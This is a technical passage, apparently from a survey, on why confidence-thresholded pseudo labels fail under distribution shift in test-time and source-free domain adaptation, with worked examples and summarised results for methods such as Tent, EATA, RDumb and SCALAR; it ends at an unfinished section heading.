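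The worked example meets these conditions exactly. The margin of a negative input is $-2x$, which follows a bell curve with mean $-2$ and standard deviation 2. Only 15.9% of negative inputs start with the correct label, so accuracy within that class falls as the threshold rises. Across the whole target, the margins form an equal mixture of two bell curves and 57.9% of inputs start with the correct label, so overall accuracy rises with the threshold.

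Classes with a starting accuracy below 50% are common under shift. *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that an unadapted ResNet was right less than half the time on five of the twelve classes in VisDA-2017, with accuracy ranging from 30.6% on skateboards down to 6.3% on knives. If the margins in these classes are roughly symmetric, raising the threshold would make the retained labels within them even less accurate.

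### Unbounded label noise

Research on training with wrong labels mostly studies mistakes by human annotators or image search engines. It usually assumes bounded noise, meaning that the correct label is still the most probable one for every input. The best possible classifier meets this condition on its source data. It always picks the most probable class, so with two classes its chance of error at any input is at most 50%.

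Yi and colleagues prove that a shift can break the condition. Their setting generalises the worked example to $d$ dimensions. In the source, the two classes are spherical normal distributions with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and the target moves both centres by the same vector $\Delta$. The error rate depends on how far the classes move along the line between their centres, as a fraction of the distance between them:

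$$\alpha=\frac{\Delta^{\top}(\mu_2-\mu_1)}{\|\mu_2-\mu_1\|^2}$$

A sideways shift has $\alpha=0$ and leaves the error rate unchanged. In the worked example, the negative class is class 1, and the classes are 4 apart and shift by 3, so $\alpha=0.75$.

Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a region $R$ in which the source classifier's label is wrong with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.01. An input belongs to $R$ if it meets two conditions:

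- It lies close enough to the shifted centre of class 1 that it almost certainly belongs to that class.
- It lies on the class 2 side of the old boundary, so the source classifier assigns it to class 2.

Such inputs exist whenever

$$\alpha>\frac{1}{d}\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

This condition is easier to satisfy when the classes are farther apart. Yi and colleagues argue that it is easy to satisfy because neural networks usually have high-dimensional inputs, but their proof assumes that the class centres differ by $\sigma$ in every coordinate, which makes $d$ the squared distance between the centres in units of $\sigma$. For centres $D$ standard deviations apart, the same derivation gives $\alpha>\frac{1}{D^2}\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$, so extra dimensions make the condition easier to satisfy only if they increase $D$. Well-separated classes are easy to classify in the source, but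 they also leave more room for a shifted input to belong clearly to one class and fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

In the worked example, $D=4$ and the condition for $\delta=0.05$ is $\alpha>0.18$, which the shift easily meets. The region runs from $x=0$ to $x=2.26$ and contains 37% of the target inputs. Between 0.74 and 2.26, the classifier is at least 95% confident and at least 95% likely to be wrong. A quarter of target inputs fall in that range, so they pass a threshold of 0.95.

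Clear photographs have an almost certain true label, so any other pseudo label is wrong with probability near 1, with or without a shift. The theorem adds that even the best possible source classifier misclassifies a whole region of inputs. Yi and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the share of target inputs in this region, and the bound grows with the shift.

### Why noise-robust losses fail in that region

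Some loss functions tolerate bounded noise by design. For any prediction $h$, their losses over all possible labels add up to a constant $C$. Mean absolute error has this property and ordinary cross-entropy doesn't. With two classes, let $\eta$ be the probability that the label of a given input is wrong, $y$ the true class and $k$ the other one. The expected loss on the noisy label is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(h,y)+\eta\,\ell(h,k)=\eta C+(1-2\eta)\,\ell(h,y)$$

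When $\eta$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\eta$ is positive, so the prediction that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the loss on the true label. The factor turns negative when $\eta$ exceeds one half, and training then favours the prediction with the highest loss on the true label. At $x=1.5$ in the worked example, $\eta$ is 0.9975 and the factor is $-0.995$, close to the full reversal at $-1$.

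With more classes, each wrong label must be less probable than the correct one. In theory, such a loss can tolerate an error rate of almost 90% if errors spread evenly over ten classes, but the limit is 50% if they all go to the same wrong class. A moderate number of consistent errors can therefore do more damage than a large number of random ones, which is the reason for the earlier premise that errors should be scattered.

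Yi and colleagues prove that the minimiser of such a loss disagrees with the correct classifier on inputs in $R$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. In their experiments on four adaptation benchmarks, however, three noise-robust losses did better than cross-entropy, though worse than a method based on the model's early predictions. They suggest that real pseudo labels contain both bounded and unbounded noise, which would explain the partial improvement.

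### Bounding the noise on selected inputs

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation*, accept the theorem but question how widely it applies. It assumes that every class moves by the same vector, whereas real shifts often affect classes differently. It also requires a substantial shift along the line between the classes. And it describes the whole target domain, while most adaptation methods train only on a selected part of it.

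They define a "safe subspace" of inputs that pass two checks. The confidence must be at least $\tau$, and at least a share $\rho$ of the neighbouring inputs must have the same pseudo label, also with confidence of at least $\tau$. They then assume that, for every input with confidence of at least $\tau$, the true probability of the pseudo label falls short of the confidence by less than some amount $\beta$. It follows that the chance of a wrong label satisfies

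$$\eta(x)\le 1-\tau+\beta$$

The noise is therefore bounded if $\tau-\beta>\tfrac12$. At a threshold of $\tau=0.95$, the bound holds as long as confidence exceeds the true probability by less than 0.45. If the model's outputs equal the true target probabilities, $\beta$ is zero and the guarantee is the same as under calibration.

Nobody can measure $\beta$ without target labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that no source-free method can certify its pseudo labels without some assumption of this sort. They also say that this inequality does not use agreement between neighbours. That agreement serves as practical evidence by excluding isolated confident predictions.

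The worked example shows how much the inequality depends on the assumption. At $x=1.5$ the confidence is 0.998 and the true probability of the label is 0.002, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.995. The inequality then limits the chance of error to 1.045, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The neighbour check doesn't help either, because inputs near 1.5 all get the same wrong label with high confidence.

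In this example, the noise becomes bounded at thresholds above 0.999994. About 2.3% of the negative inputs still pass these thresholds, and 99.9% of those have the wrong label. So the noise can be bounded at each retained input even when almost all of a class is lost. Wang and colleagues' bound on total target error accounts for this by adding the error on inputs outside the safe subspace. In the example, those inputs make up half of the target, and 98% of them are negative.

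Their result doesn't contradict Yi and colleagues. Some confident subsets have bounded noise and others don't, and the confidence scores alone can't distinguish them.

### Extrapolation in ReLU networks

In the worked example, the relation between inputs and labels changed. Neural networks can also be confidently wrong because of how they extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the source data.

Many networks consist of linear steps and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this to prove that confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction. The proof goes as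 follows:

1. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $s$. The regions are convex, so the path can't leave one and come back to it later. There are finitely many of them, so the path eventually stays in a single region.
2. In that region, the score of class $k$ is $s\,\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed.
3. As $s$ grows, the class with the largest $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ pulls away from all the others, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

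This requires only that no two classes have the same $v_k$ within a region, which is almost certain in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the effect, because dividing the scores by a constant only means that $s$ has to be larger to reach the same confidence. Radial basis function networks avoid it because their scores depend on the distance to the training examples and fade to zero far away, so all classes end up about equally probable.

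The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks on random noise, which they scaled up until confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. After they brought the pixel values back into the valid range, confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of the noise images on each of four networks.

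The effect was milder on real images from other datasets. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test set, 0.800 on house numbers, 0.764 on the related CIFAR-100 and 0.738 on photos of classrooms. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, but not nearly as far as it should for a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes. These averages don't show how many images would pass a threshold of 0.95.

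Training can make networks less confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues did this by penalising confidence on noise images and altered versions of them. For the CIFAR-10 network, this cut the average confidence on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263, but confidence stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100 and rose slightly on classroom images, to 0.745. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, with a suitable extra class, confidence in the original classes can't become arbitrarily high far from the training data.

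In most adaptation problems, the target images show the same kinds of objects as the source images, but in a different style. These images are probably more like CIFAR-100 than noise, so neither remedy is likely to remove many of the confident errors on them.

### Reliance on spurious features

Networks can be confidently wrong on inputs quite similar to the source data if they rely on a spurious feature, one that was correlated with the label in training but doesn't determine it. If the two types of bird in Waterbirds were equally common, a network that used only the background would be justified in predicting with 0.95 confidence on the training set, but it would be right only half the time on the test set.

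The bird determines the correct label in both sets, so a model that relied only on the bird could handle the shift. Most errors are on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which were rare in training.

Entropy is the usual filter in test-time adaptation. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) groups the images by their combination of bird and background. In the group where the network did worst, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy, so a filter that kept only those images would have kept the group's worst labels. Heat maps of very low-entropy images show that the network relied mainly on the bird for correct predictions and relatively more on the background for wrong ones, which may explain the low accuracy.

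Jones and colleagues got less consistent results on the same dataset. As they raised the threshold, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. The group started above 50% accuracy, but its margins were skewed towards confident errors, so their theorem does not cover it.

Results on their other datasets also varied. On CelebA, a hair-colour classification task in which gender is the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy started below 50% and fell as confidence rose. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, discarding half of the predictions raised worst-group accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's accuracy from 77% to 95%. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, so the average alone does not show the differences between groups.

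### The linear-classifier argument

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* also gives a theoretical reason why entropy can't detect reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose a linear classifier uses separate features of an image, such as shape and background, each with a value $v_i$ between 0 and 1. It computes a score $a=\sum_i\theta_i v_i$ and predicts class $+1$ if the score is positive and class $-1$ otherwise.

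Features that correlated with class $+1$ in training have positive weights. Some of them, such as shape, still correlate with it in the target domain, while others, such as background, no longer do. Either kind can produce a confident prediction of $+1$, and entropy doesn't distinguish between them because it depends only on the total score.

The argument then follows what happens when the classifier lowers its entropy on one input $x$ with pseudo label $\hat y$. The gradient step changes the weights by $c\,\hat y\,v(x)$, where $c$ is a positive number. This changes the gap between the average scores of the two classes by

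$$c\,\hat y\,v(x)\cdot\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{+}[v]-\mathbb{E}_{-}[v]\bigr)$$

where the two expectations are the average features of each class in the target. If this is negative, the step brings the classes closer together, and the paper calls the input harmful.

For example, let shape and background both have a weight of 4. One image has a shape value of 1 and a background value of 0, and another has the reverse. Both get a score of 4, a confidence of 0.982 and the same entropy, so no entropy threshold can keep one and discard the other. Suppose the average shape value in the target is 0.8 for class $+1$ and 0.2 for class $-1$, while the average background value is 0.3 for class $+1$ and 0.7 for class $-1$. Training on the first image raises the shape weight by $c$, which widens the gap between the classes' average scores by $0.6c$, but training on the second raises the background weight by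 $c$, which narrows the gap by $0.4c$.

The condition for "harmful" doesn't include the true label of $x$, so an image can have the correct pseudo label and still be harmful by strengthening the classifier's reliance on the background.

The argument implies harm only if the spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses between training and testing. This happens in ColoredMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits where colour matches the class 80% of the time in training and 10% in testing. In the Waterbirds test set, background and bird type are unrelated, so the background term is zero and the condition for harm isn't met.

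A small extension can also explain harm on Waterbirds. Confident predictions that rely on the background still increase the background's weight, even when the gap between class averages doesn't narrow. The larger weight pushes predictions for waterbirds on land further towards "landbird", which would lower accuracy in that group but have little effect on average accuracy.

The same paper tests three adaptation methods that lower the entropy of a model's predictions. Tent uses all inputs, while EATA and SAR first discard those with high-entropy predictions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

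| Method | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4 | 20.1 | 83.2 | 64.9 |
| Tent | 57.1 | 9.8 | 83.0 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 60.8 | 18.0 | 82.4 | 52.4 |
| SAR | 58.4 | 12.4 | 82.6 | 53.4 |

On ColoredMNIST, average and worst-group accuracy both fell, as the argument implies. They fell less with EATA and SAR, which discard high-entropy inputs, than with Tent. The filtering may have helped there, though the methods also differ in other ways. On Waterbirds, average accuracy barely changed while worst-group accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, and EATA and SAR did slightly worse than Tent.

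However, Chen and colleagues (2020), cited in the paper, proved that in a particular setting self-training can avoid using spurious features if the source model is accurate and the spurious correlation is absent from the target. The paper describes these conditions as hard to meet in practice. Waterbirds roughly meets the second condition, so the losses there suggest that the source model's accuracy matters a good deal.

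## What happens when a model trains on its confident errors

The fifth premise, stability, concerns what happens once training starts. Training on the retained labels changes the model, which then produces the confidence scores for the next round. If the first round of labels contained confident errors, those errors help determine the scores used to filter the next round.

### How one update reinforces a wrong label

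For a single retained input, the loss is $-\log p_{\hat y}$, and its derivative with respect to the score of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\bigl(-\log p_{\hat y}\bigr)=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=\hat y]$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the scores raises the pseudo label's score by $\eta(1-p_{\hat y})$ and lowers every other score by $\eta p_k$. Confidence therefore rises whether the pseudo label is right or wrong.

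In practice, the step changes weights that many inputs share, so it also affects inputs that didn't pass. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the classifier's score is $wx+b$ with $w=4$ and $b=0$, and the shift has moved the centre of the negative class to 1. An input at $x=0.8$ gets the wrong label "positive" with confidence 0.961 and passes a threshold of 0.95. An input at $x=0.7$ gets the same wrong label with confidence 0.943, so it is filtered out. Training only on the first input, with $\eta=1$, adds $(1-p)x$ to $w$ and $1-p$ to $b$ at each step.

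| Steps taken | Confidence at $x=0.8$ | Confidence at $x=0.7$ | Does the second input pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.961 | 0.943 | no |
| 1 | 0.963 | 0.946 | no |
| 2 | 0.965 | 0.949 | no |
| 3 | 0.967 | 0.951 | yes |

From the fourth step on, the model trains on both errors. Correct "negative" labels would counteract them, but very few pass the threshold.

The training steps get smaller as the model becomes more confident in its pseudo labels. FixMatch keeps them larger by training on heavily distorted copies of the inputs, so the model learns faster from wrong labels as well as correct ones.

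Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the term confirmation bias for a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo labels. The network grows more confident in its errors and tends to resist later changes. This happens even without distribution shift. With 4,000 labelled images, their basic method, which has no threshold, had an error of 11.40% on CIFAR-10 and 48.54% on CIFAR-100. Adding mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training on blends of two images and their labels, reduced the error to 7.16% and 41.80%.

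With only 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, mixup alone still left an error of 32.10%. Arazo and colleagues therefore also set a minimum number of labelled images per batch, so that training always included some correct labels. Source-free adaptation can't do this because it has no labelled images available.

### Entropy minimisation and collapse

Tent, one of the methods in the Waterbirds comparison, does without explicit pseudo labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt a model by directly minimising the entropy $H$ of its outputs on each batch of target inputs. A gradient step on the scores changes the score of class $k$ by

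$$\eta\,p_k\,(\log p_k+H)$$

Minimising entropy by gradient descent raises the logit of any class whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, that cut-off is 0.41, so only the top class's logit rises. The top class's logit never falls, so entropy minimisation is a softer version of training on the model's own top prediction.

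Tent limits how much the model can change. It updates only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and takes one step per batch. It also replaces the means and variances that these layers stored during source training with those of the current target batch.

Wang and colleagues point out that minimising entropy on a single input has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to its top class. They guard against this by optimising whole batches with shared parameters. However, a batch also has a trivial solution, because a model that assigns every input to the same class with certainty has zero entropy. In the strict sense, collapse means that a model predicts one class, or a few, for nearly every input.

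The one-dimensional example can reach that state when the slope is fixed and only the boundary moves. Entropy is high only near the boundary, so minimising it moves the boundary towards sparser inputs. After the shift, both classes centre to the right of the boundary, so inputs get sparser to its left. The boundary drifts left until the model labels nearly everything "positive" and accuracy falls from 57.9% to about 50%. Training on the labels that pass a threshold of 0.95 pushes the boundary in the same direction. The boundary ends up in a sparse region, as Lee's cluster assumption favours, but it no longer separates the two classes.

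### Accuracy on long streams

Early tests of Tent and similar methods adapted the model separately to each corruption, so they were unlikely to reveal a slow decline. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built much longer tests in which one ImageNet-C corruption gradually gives way to another over 7.5 million images. They kept the difficulty constant within each stream and ran 27 streams, combining three difficulty levels, three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions. They call a method collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model, which is broader than the strict definition.

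The table gives average accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50. The short stream has 750,000 images. ETA trains only on low-entropy predictions that differ enough from its earlier predictions, and EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the source weights. CoTTA averages weights over time and randomly restores a few of them to their source values.

| Method | Short stream | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
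|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is the most relevant method here because it filters by entropy. It did very well on the short stream, but its accuracy fell to about 1% on the medium long streams, so its filter evidently delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The version that only replaced the normalisation statistics never collapsed, so the damage came from the gradient updates.

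EATA's weight penalty prevented collapse in this table. With a Vision Transformer, however, EATA reached 38.5% accuracy on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. When Press and colleagues loosened EATA's entropy cut-off from $0.4\log 1000$ to $0.7\log 1000$, its accuracy fell almost to chance at every difficulty level. So a strict filter can matter a lot, even if it isn't enough by itself.

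RDumb is ETA with the model reset to its source weights every 1,000 steps. This works because adaptation is fast. On the corruptions that Press and colleagues held out for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. However, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply right after each reset and that the best interval probably varies from case to case. The same work found long-run decline on other kinds of shift, including artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and in newer methods that average weights over time.

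### Why accuracy first rises and then falls

A model can gain accuracy early in adaptation even when its initial predictions on the adaptation images are all wrong. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) used Tent to adapt a network to images with moderate Gaussian noise, then measured its accuracy on separate noisy images. Accuracy rose by 12.38% when they used all the adaptation images. It still rose by 10.50% when they removed the 45% of images that the network had initially classified correctly, and by 7.88% when they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses.

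This is hard to explain if each wrong label does harm. Press and colleagues propose an explanation based on the network's internal representations, or embeddings. They ran Tent for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images and tracked how tightly the embeddings clustered and how far the clusters lay from the average embeddings of clean images of each class.

Clustering improved in more than 98% of cases, both in the first phase, when accuracy was rising, and in the second, when it was falling. The distance from the clean embeddings changed little in the first phase but grew in the second, where its growth had a correlation of $-0.79$ with the change in accuracy. Entropy minimisation therefore seems to raise accuracy as long as the tightening clusters stay near the right classes, and to lower it once they drift away.

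This evidence is correlational and comes from image corruptions. But if the account is right, it limits what a threshold can do. In the first phase, it matters surprisingly little which images the model trains on. In the second, the whole representation gradually drifts, and the confidence of a single prediction doesn't measure that drift. ETA's collapse fits this account.

### Loss of calibration during adaptation

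Amin and Kim (2025), in *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, use "over-certainty" for the poor calibration that results when adaptation lowers entropy too far. An earlier preprint, Amin and Kim (2024), *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern UDA Algorithms*, reports measurements on Office-Home. For the Art images, average entropy was 0.99 without adaptation, 0.78 after Tent and 0.25 after T3A, which rebuilds each class's centre from low-entropy target images. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.313, 0.328 and 0.433 respectively. The ordering was the same for clip art and product pictures. Tent's effect on ECE here was small, and most of the miscalibration was present before adaptation.

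The effect can be much larger. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and found that calibration error tripled from start to finish. The type of noise never changed, so the increase came from the adaptation. As the model becomes more overconfident, more wrong labels pass a fixed threshold.

Overconfidence isn't universal, however. In *MIRA*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tracked two networks while Tent adapted them to foggy ImageNet images. Confidence stayed above accuracy throughout for a ResNet-34 and below it for an EfficientNet-B0. Amin and Kim also acknowledge that lower entropy sometimes improves calibration. For vision-language models, *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) concludes from a broad benchmark that test-time adaptation improves accuracy at the expense of trustworthiness, which it assesses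 partly through calibration. These calibration results don't establish whether ranking deteriorates too.

### Narrowing class usage

A model on its way to strict collapse uses fewer and fewer classes, and this can be measured without labels. The class-proportion distance used on VisDA-2017 requires the true proportions. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, instead compute an effective number of classes from the average output $\bar p$ over a window of recent inputs:

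$$C_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log\bar p_k\Bigr)$$

$C_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1,000 if the model spreads its predictions evenly over 1,000 classes, and 50 if it uses only 50 of them equally. In experiments on ImageNet-C, error tended to rise as $C_{\mathrm{eff}}$ fell. A low value isn't always a bad sign, since the stream may contain only a few classes.

The SCALAR method rebalances the labels before the model trains on them. It stores the outputs for the latest 1,024 inputs and rescales them so that each class gets a roughly equal share of the total probability. Suppose it stored only two outputs, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The class totals are 1.5 and 0.5, and the target is 1 for each.

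1. Dividing each class by its total gives (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8).
2. Making each input's probabilities sum to one again gives (0.75, 0.25) and (0.33, 0.67).

The less certain input has switched to the neglected class, and the totals are now 1.08 and 0.92. SCALAR repeats these two steps five times. In its usual setting, half of the training loss comes from the rebalanced labels and half from the original objective.

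Amar and Lindenbaum added SCALAR to three adaptation methods and varied the adaptation speed, mainly through the learning rate. In one of these methods, a student model trains on labels from a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's. They tested this teacher–student method and EATA on streams in which most images came from a changing minority of classes. They counted a run as collapsed if error on clean images exceeded 95% afterwards.

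| Method and speed | Error without SCALAR (%) | Runs collapsed | Error with SCALAR (%) | Runs collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher–student, low | 47.5 | 0 of 3 | 49.1 | 0 of 3 |
| Teacher–student, medium | 48.3 | 0 of 3 | 42.9 | 0 of 3 |
| Teacher–student, high | 86.8 | 2 of 3 | 48.1 | 0 of 3 |
| EATA, stable | 50.8 | 0 of 3 | 49.6 | 0 of 3 |
| EATA, aggressive | 77.0 | 4 of 8 | 57.0 | 0 of 8 |
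| Tent, optimal | 67.5 | 0 of 3 | 66.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Tent, medium | 88.3 | 3 of 3 | 67.4 | 0 of 3 |
| Tent, high | 95.9 | 3 of 3 | 69.8 | 0 of 3 |

SCALAR prevented every collapse in the table. In the fast teacher–student setting, it cut ECE from 0.73 to 0.07. When Amar and Lindenbaum replaced the rebalanced labels with labels that were only sharpened, two of three runs still collapsed. This suggests that the narrowing of class usage contributes to collapse and isn't just a result of it.

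The largest gains come from rather artificial conditions, though. The aggressive setting for EATA uses 60 times its stable learning rate, and the medium and high settings for Tent use 320 and 600 times its best learning rate. The EATA runs also omit EATA's weight penalty. At sensible learning rates, SCALAR changed the error by only a point or two, and it increased the error of the slow teacher–student method.

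Equal class shares can also be the wrong target. When only 50 of the 1,000 classes appeared in the stream, EATA at a cautious learning rate improved from 51.2% error in the first pass to 44.2% in the fifth. With SCALAR, it reached only 48.7%. Supplying the true class proportions lowered the error to 42.6%, but a deployed model wouldn't normally have them.

### Adversarial inputs

A model that updates itself online can also learn from inputs designed to mislead it, which can reduce its accuracy for other users. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies overstated the danger by giving attackers unrealistic access to the model or to other users' data. Under more realistic assumptions, they found adaptation methods more robust than previously believed, though still at risk. They consider confidence thresholds, data augmentation,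 averaging weights over time and randomly restoring some weights to be promising defences. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes another defence, which uses medians instead of means in the normalisation statistics so that a few malicious inputs have less influence, and proposes a protective module that can be added to existing methods.

### Shifts that self-training can correct

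The same update can correct errors instead of reinforcing them when the shift is smaller. If both classes in the one-dimensional example move up by 1 instead of 3, the negative class centres on $-1$ and the positive class on 3. The old boundary at 0 now lies between the two centres, and inputs get sparser to its right. Minimising entropy therefore moves the boundary to 1, halfway between the classes, and accuracy rises from 92.0% to 97.7%. The boundary moves in the opposite direction once the shift exceeds about 2, the point at which half of the negative class starts with the wrong label.

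New normalisation statistics can correct even the larger shift, because subtracting the target mean cancels any movement the two classes share, provided the class proportions stay the same. If 90% of the target inputs were negative, the mean would be 1.4 instead of 3, and the classifier would still mislabel 34% of the negative class. This may be one reason streams with uneven classes are harder for these methods.

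Image corruptions seem to be a favourable case for self-training. On the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues report an error of 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new normalisation statistics, 15.7% when thresholded pseudo labels were added, and 14.3% with Tent. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding errors were 67.2%, 42.6%, 41.2% and 37.3%. Self-training reduced the error on both datasets, although most of the improvement came from the normalisation statistics.

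Adaptation can succeed even when starting accuracy is low. On the hardest long streams, the unadapted network was right only 1.5% of the time, and RDumb raised this to 9.6%. With a thousand classes, a network can be wrong about most images and still have embeddings that form useful clusters.

Tent's results on digits depend heavily on the direction of adaptation. When a model trained on photographed house numbers was adapted to handwritten digits, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass and to 8.2% in ten. In the opposite direction, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a method that trained jointly on the labelled handwritten digits and the unlabelled house numbers had an error of 38.7%.

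## Moving the threshold or recalibrating the score

A fixed cut-off of 0.95 doesn't adjust for how confident a model tends to be, how well it has learned each class or how far the target distribution has shifted. Many proposed fixes still filter by confidence but either change the cut-off or rescale the score.

### Thresholds for each class

Zhang (2021), in *FlexMatch*, lowers the threshold for classes that the model has learned less well. As *Exploring the Boundaries of Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) explains, FlexMatch judges this by the number of confident predictions in each class $k$:

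$$n_k=\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c(x_i)\ge\tau]\;\mathbf{1}[\hat y(x_i)=k]$$

In its simplest version, FlexMatch sets the threshold for class $k$ to $\tau\,n_k/\max_j n_j$, where $n_k$ is the number of confident predictions for that class. With $\tau=0.95$, a class with half as many confident predictions as the leading class gets a threshold of 0.475. In tests with four labelled images per class and no deliberate shift, FlexMatch's error was 14% lower than FixMatch's on CIFAR-100 and 19% lower on STL-10, in relative terms.

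*FreeMatch* (2022) replaces the fixed 0.95 as well. Its global threshold $\tau_t$ is a moving average of the model's confidence on unlabelled inputs, and each class scales it by $\tilde p_t(k)$, a moving average of the probability that the model gives that class:

$$\tau_t(k)=\frac{\tilde p_t(k)}{\max_j \tilde p_t(j)}\,\tau_t$$

Suppose average confidence is 0.90 and the model's average probability is 0.20 for "car" and 0.02 for "knife". The thresholds are 0.90 for cars and 0.09 for knives. With twelve classes, the top probability is always at least 0.083, so almost every "knife" label passes. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) says the global part is useful because low thresholds early in training use more of the data and higher ones later suppress wrong labels.

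Both rules assume that a class is rare among the confident labels because the model hasn't learned it yet. Under shift, a class can also be rare because the model confidently gives its inputs another label, and a lower threshold can't recover those inputs. In the one-dimensional example where both classes move up by 3, the lowest possible threshold for "negative" labels is 0.5, which passes all of them. If the threshold for "positive" labels stays at 0.95, the share of negative inputs that pass with the correct label rises from 4% to 16%, but 60% still pass as "positive". Accuracy among the retained labels rises only from 63.3% to 65.7%.

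### Thresholds relative to source confidence

*AdaMatch* (2021), which was designed for shifted data, sets the target threshold at 0.9 times the model's average confidence on labelled source images. If that average is 0.60 early in training, the threshold is 0.54, and if it later rises to 0.97, the threshold rises to 0.87. This is useful when overall confidence differs between models or changes during training. The method requires source data during adaptation, so source-free methods can't use it.

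However, the rule sets the threshold from confidence on the source, and the wrong pseudo labels occur on the target. In the one-dimensional example, average source confidence is 0.977, so the threshold is 0.88. It passes 88% of the target inputs, and 60.6% of their pseudo labels are correct, slightly worse than with a fixed threshold of 0.95.

### Entropy cut-offs

EATA and SAR, two of the test-time methods in the Waterbirds comparison, train only on inputs whose output entropy is below $0.4\log K$. With $K = 1{,}000$ classes, this threshold is $0.4\times 6.908$, or about 2.76.

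This cut-off can accept outputs with very low confidence. An output spread evenly over 15 classes has an entropy of $\log 15$, about 2.71, so it passes with a confidence of only 0.067. An output that gives one class 0.65 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 has an entropy of 3.07 and fails. With many classes, an entropy cut-off therefore mostly tests whether the model has narrowed the answer to a small group. With ten classes the cut-off is 0.92, so an even split between two classes passes and an even split among three fails.

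The assumption is that low-entropy inputs have shifted only mildly, so training on them is fairly safe. As a second precaution, SAR looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) compared these methods in *WISE-ATTA*, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. On one continuous stream of corruptions, the error was 70.9% for Tent, which has no filter, 60.7% for SAR and 56.9% for ETA, which is EATA without its weight penalty. When they reset the model at each new corruption, the errors were 56.9%, 56.2% and 52.0%. SAR and ETA beat Tent by much more on the continuous stream, where errors can accumulate, although the methods differ in more than their filters.

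### Thresholds that follow a changing stream

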